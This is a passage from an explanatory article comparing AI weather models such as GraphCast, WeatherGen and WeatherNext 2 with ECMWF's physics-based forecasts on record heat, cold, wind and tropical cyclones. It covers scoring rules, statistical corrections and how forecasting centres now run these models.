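The fit also removes some false alarms, because it gives probability only to outcomes that occurred in a given cell during the test year. If no record occurred there, every model gets a perfect score of zero, however many records it forecast. Cold records occurred in 7% of cells, so false alarms for record cold in the other 93% had no effect on the score. The twPCRPS includes cases without records, but it counts false alarms much less fully than the threshold-weighted error does.

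*Towards Fair Comparisons* describes a stricter test in which the team fitted the correction to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. Only HRES and Pangu-Weather had the necessary forecasts. For the highest and lowest 1% of values, the ranking mostly stayed the same, with Pangu-Weather generally ahead. The errors were larger than when the team fitted and tested the correction on the same year, and about six times as large for air pressure one day ahead.

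The stricter test couldn't rank the models on records, because both got identical scores. The correction can only predict values that occurred in its training years, and those years were part of the archive that defined the records, so it gave every new record a probability of zero. A weather service would need a different correction, perhaps one based on extreme value theory, to turn the potential skill on records into actual forecasts.

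The June study's coarse grid is another limitation because it may hide local detail that HRES forecasts well. The October study used the finer grid, which may be one reason HRES did better there. Both studies corrected each cell separately, without using information from neighbouring cells. A forecast that puts a storm one cell too far east could be useful to a forecaster but score poorly.

Differences between the models can also be too small to establish locally. The June study tested whether any model was significantly better than all the others at forecasting the top 1% of values in each cell. In 93.5% of combinations of cell, variable and lead time, no single model was significantly better than the rest, and the AI models were not all significantly better than HRES. Each cell has little data, so this doesn't contradict the global averages, but it makes them a weak guide to the best model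 for a particular place.

### Choosing a score when misses cost more

A hospital may lose little by preparing for a heatwave that doesn't come, but a great deal if one arrives without warning. The outcome-weighted error suits such a user poorly because it would favour a service that warned every day. The threshold-weighted error also suits the hospital poorly, because it penalises false alarms more than misses. Biegert and colleagues warn against reading its three-to-one ratio as an economic cost.

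Per 100 heat records in 2022, HRES caught 23 more than GraphCast and gave 69 more false alarms, or three extra false alarms for each extra hit. For a user who has to rely on the forecasts as they are, HRES is therefore the better choice when a miss does more than roughly three times as much harm as a false alarm, assuming that all misses are equally harmful and so are all false alarms.

| HRES is the better choice if a miss costs more than | Heat | Cold | Wind |
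|---|---|---|---|
| compared with GraphCast | 3.0 false alarms | 1.2 false alarms | 1.5 false alarms |
| compared with Aurora | 3.3 false alarms | 2.1 false alarms | 2.0 false alarms |

Many users of severe weather warnings probably have cost ratios above these. But the counts combine forecasts from 1 to 10 days ahead, and the break-even point may differ greatly with lead time. A user could instead lower the warning level for an AI model, which would catch more records but also cause more false alarms.

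A better score for this user would weight misses and false alarms by the harm each does. If a miss is *k* times as harmful as a false alarm, acting is the better choice whenever the probability of a record is above 1/(*k* + 1), which is 10% for *k* = 9. The probability passes 10% when the 90th percentile of the forecast distribution passes the old record.

Taggart's method provides a matching score for such percentiles. Let *f*⁺ and *o*⁺ be the amounts by which the forecast and the outcome exceed the record, or zero if they don't exceed it, and let *α* = *k*/(*k* + 1). The penalty is

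$$\alpha\,(o^+-f^+)\ \text{ if } o\ge f,\qquad (1-\alpha)\,(f^+-o^+)\ \text{ if } f>o$$

With *k* = 9, the penalty for missing a record broken by 2 K is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the penalty for a false alarm 2 K above the record is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The ratio of the two penalties is 9 whatever the value on the other side of the record. Unlike the outcome-weighted error, this score still penalises a forecaster who predicts a record every day.

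The choice of percentile can change which of two systems ranks higher, even at a single weather station. Taggart compared two Australian systems on heavy rain in Sydney from July 2018 to June 2020. One was better at forecasting the 90th percentile one day ahead but worse at forecasting the 25th.

HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora don't produce a 90th percentile, so applying this score to their raw values would mainly favour whichever model tends to forecast higher values. The user first needs a probability distribution, from either a statistical correction that works on new data or an ensemble.

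## Newer AI ensembles on record heat

Several newer AI models produce ensembles, which give users those probabilities directly. Zhang and colleagues wrote that probabilistic AI models avoid the smoothing of deterministic ones but probably still have trouble extrapolating to record-breaking events, because both kinds learn from the same ERA5 data. By June 2026, Zhang and Engelke were testing some of these models and, as Dumé reported, suspected similar limits.

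Leonardo Olivetti, who co-wrote the study of the most extreme 5% of weather, told Tandon in April that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were an "older generation" of AI models. He said newer probabilistic models "claim to better capture extremes". In the same article, Engelke thought these models were more likely to capture a record because they produce several possible outcomes.

In October 2026, Wessel and colleagues reported that two newer AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, forecast record heat on land better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

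### How the AI models produce many outcomes

WeatherGen is the operational version of GenCast, a Google DeepMind model. WeatherNext 2 comes from Google DeepMind and Google Research. Their developers trained both models on ERA5 and then further on HRES-fc0.

GenCast, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it in stages, guided by the current weather, until a plausible map of the weather 12 hours ahead remains. Repeating the process with different noise gives different forecasts, which form an ensemble. Each 12-hour step takes 20 stages and 39 runs of the network, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), a study of tropical cyclones.

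WeatherNext 2 runs a network only once for each six-hour step. Its design, called FGN (Functional Generative Network), combines four separately trained networks. Each produces several ensemble members by randomly varying its own calculations in ways it learned during training. According to Google's announcement, *WeatherNext 2*, the model can provide hundreds of possible scenarios.

FGN's developers trained it on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rates a whole set of possible outcomes instead of a single value. If *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast and *y* is the outcome,

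$$\mathrm{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,E|X-X'|$$

The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second rewards spread. The earlier example had a 40% chance of 42 °C, a 60% chance of 36 °C and an old record of 39 °C.

| Forecast | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| Both outcomes, with the right odds | 1.44 K |
| Always 36 °C, the median | 2.40 K |
| Always 38.4 °C, the average | 2.88 K |

When a record has a 40% chance of being broken, training on squared error would favour forecasting the average outcome, whereas training on the CRPS favours an ensemble in which 40% of the members break the record. GenCast aims for the same result by training each member to look like weather that could really happen. Neither method adds hotter weather to the training data, so the ensembles could still fail on records if the main problem is extrapolating beyond that data.

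### The test on heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues used forecasts of temperature 2 metres above land for 12 to 120 hours ahead. All the models started at 00 UTC from ECMWF's real-time state, and HRES-fc0 was the reference. The records include exceptionally hot nights.

Weather services rarely issue the raw output of an ensemble, so the researchers also tested a statistically corrected version of ECMWF's. For each grid cell and lead time, they used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to fit a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

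$$\mu=a+b\,m+\text{seasonal terms}\qquad\qquad \sigma^2=\gamma+\delta s^2$$

Here *m* and *s*² are the mean and variance of the ensemble. The correction can remove a steady cold bias and widen an ensemble whose members are too similar.

Their measure of how well a model forecasts the occurrence of a record is the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast probability of a record, and *o* is 1 when a record occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the score for one case is

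$$(p-o)^2$$

and lower is better. In the simplest version, *p* is the share of members above the old record, so 15 members out of 50 give 30%. That forecast scores 0.49 if the record occurs and 0.09 if it doesn't. When the true chance is 30%, an honest forecaster expects a score of 0.21, one who always announces a record expects 0.70, and one who never does expects 0.30. Exaggeration therefore doesn't pay, and false alarms count in full.

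The first two rows of the table show the reduction in average Brier score relative to ECMWF's raw ensemble at a lead time of 72 hours. The third row shows the number of records that occurred divided by the number that the forecast probabilities implied, also at 72 hours. The last two rows show the range over all lead times.

| | ECMWF ensemble | ECMWF ensemble, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
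|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, hottest 10% | | 11% better | 16% better | 23% better |
| Brier score, records | | 14% better | 21% better | 24% better |
| Records observed / records implied | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |
| Records above every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| RMSE of the ensemble mean on records | 2.8–4.1 K | 1.4–2.9 K | 1.4–2.9 K | 1.4–2.9 K |

An improvement of 24% means that the squared error of the probabilities was 24% smaller, not that the model caught 24% more records. The 90% intervals for the improvement are narrow, at 20–22% for WeatherGen and 23–26% for WeatherNext 2. They come from a bootstrap that resampled the forecasts in five-day blocks. This kept consecutive days and neighbouring cells together, which makes the intervals more trustworthy than the bands in the original study.

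Unprecedented heat does not appear to be a special weakness of the AI ensembles. Their advantage over ECMWF's raw ensemble was larger for records than for the hottest 10% of values, though partly because the raw ensemble did worse as the threshold rose. Their advantage changed little against the corrected version, which is a steadier baseline. Calculated from the table, WeatherNext 2 improved on the corrected ensemble by about 13% for the hottest 10% and 12% for records, and WeatherGen by about 6% and 8%.

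The effect of lead time also differed from the original study, in which HRES outperformed the AI models most in short forecasts. For the hottest 1% of values, the AI ensembles improved the Brier score by about 30% at 12 hours but only 14–18% at 120 hours.

### Why ECMWF's ensemble missed so many records

The members of ECMWF's ensemble were too similar. In a reliable ensemble, the spread of the members matches the typical error of their average. In ECMWF's, the spread was only 65–70% of that error at short lead times and about 88% at 120 hours. The forecasts were also too cool much more often than too warm. For every 100 heat records its probabilities implied three days ahead, 148 occurred.

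The share of records "above every member" is a stricter measure than the miss rate in earlier tests. Suppose the old record is 39 °C, the hottest member forecasts 41 °C and the temperature reaches 42 °C. That record counts as above every member, although at least one member forecast a record. Having more members also tends to lower this share, and WeatherNext 2 had 64, compared with 56 for WeatherGen and 50 for ECMWF's ensemble. But 14 extra members are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 39–45% against 9–17%.

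The statistical correction cut the share of records that ECMWF's ensemble missed to the level of the AI models, so many of the misses were due to faults that a weather service can correct. But the corrected ensemble overstated the probability of records, since only 72 occurred for every 100 it implied. Wessel and colleagues suspect that a normal distribution gives too much probability to extreme heat. The AI ensembles also left few records above their range, but they overstated the probability of a record by no more than a few per cent.

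Wessel and colleagues also checked whether the AI ensembles gave the right probabilities for a record's margin. If a model had a soft cap, the true margins would fall near the top of its forecast range too often. For both AI models, the distribution of the margins differed from the expected one by less than 2 percentage points at any level. This is evidence against a cap that affects most records, but the check could easily miss one that affects only the most extreme. It pools all records, so errors confined to the few with very large margins would hardly change the result.

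The advantage varied between regions. For heat extremes in Asia, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 31–32%. In Australia and the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, it improved the score for records by only 9–12%, and WeatherGen improved it by 1–2%. A few large heatwaves can determine such regional figures in a single year.

The test included the European heatwave of July 2022. On 19 July, London was hotter than in any member of ECMWF's ensemble forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead. The AI models, particularly WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. For Brussels, the AI models first forecast too much heat but corrected this as the day approached, while both versions of ECMWF's ensemble were too cool at every lead time shown.

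### HRES as a single run

Wessel and colleagues say HRES has smaller errors on records because it is a single run, which isn't pulled towards the average as deterministic AI forecasts are. For the heat records of 2022, HRES's forecast was often among the hottest fifth of ECMWF's ensemble forecasts. They therefore consider it unfair to compare HRES with those AI models on observed records alone.

Comparing one ensemble with another removes that mismatch, but Wessel and colleagues also used different models from the earlier comparison. Their AI models were newer than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and their physics-based model was ECMWF's ensemble, which in 2022 ran on a grid of about 18 km, twice the spacing of HRES. The change in ranking could therefore come from better AI models or a weaker physics-based model, as well as from a fairer test.

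An earlier result suggests that the fairer test doesn't fully explain the newer models' results. Biegert and colleagues turned the older models' single values into probabilities, which also deals with much of the mismatch, and HRES still had the best potential scores for 2022 in short forecasts. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 had their largest advantage over ECMWF's ensemble in short forecasts.

ECMWF halved the grid spacing of its ensemble to 9 km in June 2023. Wessel and colleagues hope their findings also hold for newer versions, but did not test one.

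### ERA5, HRES-fc0 and weather stations

The AI ensembles' lead was less clear when Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference. WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 still had better Brier scores for records than ECMWF's ensemble at 84 hours, which is daytime over most land, but worse scores at 72 hours, which is night over most land. At both lead times, fewer records exceeded every member of the AI ensembles than every member of ECMWF's.

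Most of the AI models' disadvantage came from records that exist only in HRES-fc0. The two models gave these records much higher probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble did, which counts as success when forecasts are scored against HRES-fc0 but as false alarms when they are scored against ERA5. A large part of the problem occurs in mountains, where HRES-fc0 (about 9 km resolution) contains local detail that ERA5 (about 31 km) smooths out. An AI model that learns this detail therefore does worse against ERA5.

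The version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 had the opposite pattern. In a test on 2020, it clearly beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5 but was the worst of the models when scored against HRES-fc0. AI models evidently learn the peculiarities of their training data, and those peculiarities matter more for records than for average weather.

Wessel and colleagues tried to allow for the disagreement by treating it as random error. They estimated how often one data set has a record where the other doesn't, and adjusted the Brier scores accordingly. The AI ensembles then scored better with either data set as the truth. But differences over mountains are systematic, and the adjustment becomes unreliable when the data sets disagree too much, so this result is weaker evidence than a comparison with measurements.

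That comparison used 5,778 weather stations. Each station's thresholds came from its own measurements for 1979–2017, and its forecast came from the nearest land cell, no more than 30 km away.

| Compared with ECMWF's ensemble, station records | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score at 72 hours | 7% better | 10% better |
| Brier score at 84 hours | 16% better | 19% better |

About half of the station records (50–52%) were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble. These shares are much higher than on the grid, probably because a thermometer measures one spot while a forecast describes a whole grid cell. The stations are not fully independent either, since ECMWF uses their measurements in both ERA5 and HRES-fc0. Still, neither AI model trained on them directly, and the ranking agrees with the one from HRES-fc0, so it is unlikely that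 the AI ensembles led only because they had learned the quirks of their reference data. The station test did not include the older AI models, so it doesn't show how they compare with HRES on temperature records.

Wessel and colleagues do not say which years of HRES-fc0 data the developers used for the extra training. If those data included 2022, an AI model would have had an unfair advantage. Chalumeau and colleagues chose test years to suit each model's training period and used 2025 for the operational models.

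The result also covers only one year and one kind of record. In a side test on 2020, Wessel and colleagues included NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks. It has no 2-metre temperature forecasts, so they used the temperature roughly 1.5 km up. NeuralGCM did better than ECMWF's ensemble for most levels of heat, but for records the difference was not statistically significant. Wessel and colleagues also write that their results don't rule out problems with extrapolation. Any such problems were too small to make the two newer models worse than ECMWF's 2022 ensemble on record heat.

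### Peak winds in tropical cyclones

Heat may be the easiest of the three kinds of record for an AI ensemble to forecast, because temperature varies smoothly from place to place and a heatwave lasts for days. Biegert and colleagues tested cold and wind records in 2022, but only with deterministic forecasts. Tropical cyclones offer some evidence on how ensembles handle extreme wind, although a cyclone's peak wind may not be a local record and often occurs over the sea.

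Chalumeau and colleagues compared FGN and the operational GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble on 53 cyclones from 2025. By then ECMWF's ensemble had its finer 9 km grid. All the storms reached hurricane strength, with sustained winds of at least 64 knots (33 m/s). The 15-day forecasts began about 12 hours before each storm's first recorded wind speed.

Both AI models were clearly better than ECMWF's ensemble at forecasting where the storms would go. The researchers turned the storm positions forecast by each ensemble's members into a probability map and checked how much probability was near the storm's true position. FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, and GenCast did better than it for 78%.

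The AI models did worse on intensity. Chalumeau and colleagues took each member's strongest wind near the storm's track, then averaged these peaks over the ensemble. At short and intermediate lead times, the peaks from FGN and GenCast were too weak compared with HRES-fc0, by similar amounts. ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of HRES-fc0 on average. FGN was better than GenCast at placing the strong winds.

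Averaging can't easily explain this weakness. If two members put the storm in different places, averaging their maps would show two weak storms, but averaging their peak winds would still give a strong wind. FGN's wind maps also had more fine detail than HRES-fc0's, so they weren't too smooth in general.

The training data is a more likely cause. Cyclones are weaker in the AI models' forecasts than in HRES-fc0, and weaker still in ERA5. FGN and GenCast forecast winds and pressures closer to ERA5's, even though their developers had trained them further on HRES-fc0. Chalumeau and colleagues say this may be a lingering influence of the first training stage, but note that the resemblance alone doesn't prove it. If they are right, the AI models' storms are too weak because the storms in their training data were too weak, not because the models failed to go beyond that data.

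The choice of storms may exaggerate the shortfall. Every storm in the test became a hurricane, but that was uncertain when the forecasts began. A reliable ensemble would include some members in which the storm stays weak, so its average peak would be too low for these storms. The study has no cases without a cyclone, so it doesn't measure how often a model forecasts a hurricane that never forms. ECMWF's ensemble had little bias on the same storms, but its range of wind speeds was too wide at short and intermediate lead times, while the AI ensembles' range was too narrow at intermediate ones.

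FGN and GenCast produced storms that were too weak, but they largely reproduced the link between stronger winds and lower pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.88 in HRES-fc0, compared with −0.83 and −0.84 in the two AI models.

### What forecasting centres run

ECMWF runs AI models alongside its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The deterministic version of its own AI model, AIFS Single, became operational in February 2025. ECMWF added AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 forecasts, on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). The current version of AIFS ENS makes 15-day forecasts four times a day on a grid of about 31 km. ECMWF trained it on ERA5 data for 1979–2022 and then on its own operational data for 2018–2024 (ECMWF technical notes).

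On 12 May 2026, thirteen days after the original study appeared, ECMWF (2026) upgraded both the IFS and AIFS and removed HRES as a separate product. HRES had by then become identical to the ensemble's "control", the member without the small changes that distinguish the others, so the high-resolution forecast continues under the name ENS control.

On the same day, ECMWF stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Aurora and FourCastNet, which it had offered as experiments. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) explain why in *Farewell to the external AI models*. They had started each model from the upgraded system's analysis over two months in early 2026. GraphCast, Aurora and the old version of AIFS made larger errors than before, while the errors of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet changed little. The three affected models had all received extra training on ECMWF's operational data, which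 usually improves forecasts but also makes a model dependent on one version of the IFS. ECMWF therefore trained the new AIFS on data from the upgraded system before the switch.

Other national weather services now run their own AI models, which was another reason ECMWF dropped the experiments. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues list AICON at Germany's weather service, GEML at Environment and Climate Change Canada, and AIGFS and AIGEFS at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Google has since moved on to WeatherNext 3, which starts a new 64-member ensemble every hour. Google says the model uses live satellite images as well as ECMWF's analysis.

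In KIT's press release on the original study, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang advises against relying solely on AI for high-risk uses, and the research team suggests using AI and physics-based models in parallel. Fischer told Tandon that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly.

In April, outside scientists broadly agreed with the study's findings. Martin Schultz of the University of Cologne found the result "not too surprising" and thought it justified keeping physics-based models despite the computing power they need. Olivetti also advised against relying too heavily on the AI models. Kyle Hilburn of Colorado State University noted that the study leaves out extreme rain. All three commented before the October results, which weaken the case against AI forecasts of record heat but leave the case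 on cold and wind largely unchanged.

More recent comments are more favourable to AI but don't call for abandoning physics-based models. William Collins of the University of East Anglia told Tandon (2026), in *Experts*, that AI systems are now "absolutely competitive" with the leading physics-based ones. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, writes that AIFS and WeatherNext 3 perform well on short-term forecasts, sometimes better than physics-based models. Schmidt also describes tests with uniformly warmer oceans, in which AI models trained on ERA5 gave widely differing and mostly unreliable results. Uniform ocean warming is a much larger departure from the training data than a heat record in one grid cell, and it matters more for climate projections than for a forecast of next week.

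The AI models in daily use also depend on physics-based ones. AIFS starts from the IFS's estimate of the current weather, and ECMWF made ERA5 with an older version of the IFS. Developers have begun to build AI models that forecast directly from observations, but a centre that switched entirely to AIFS or WeatherNext 3 would still need a physics-based model for the starting state.
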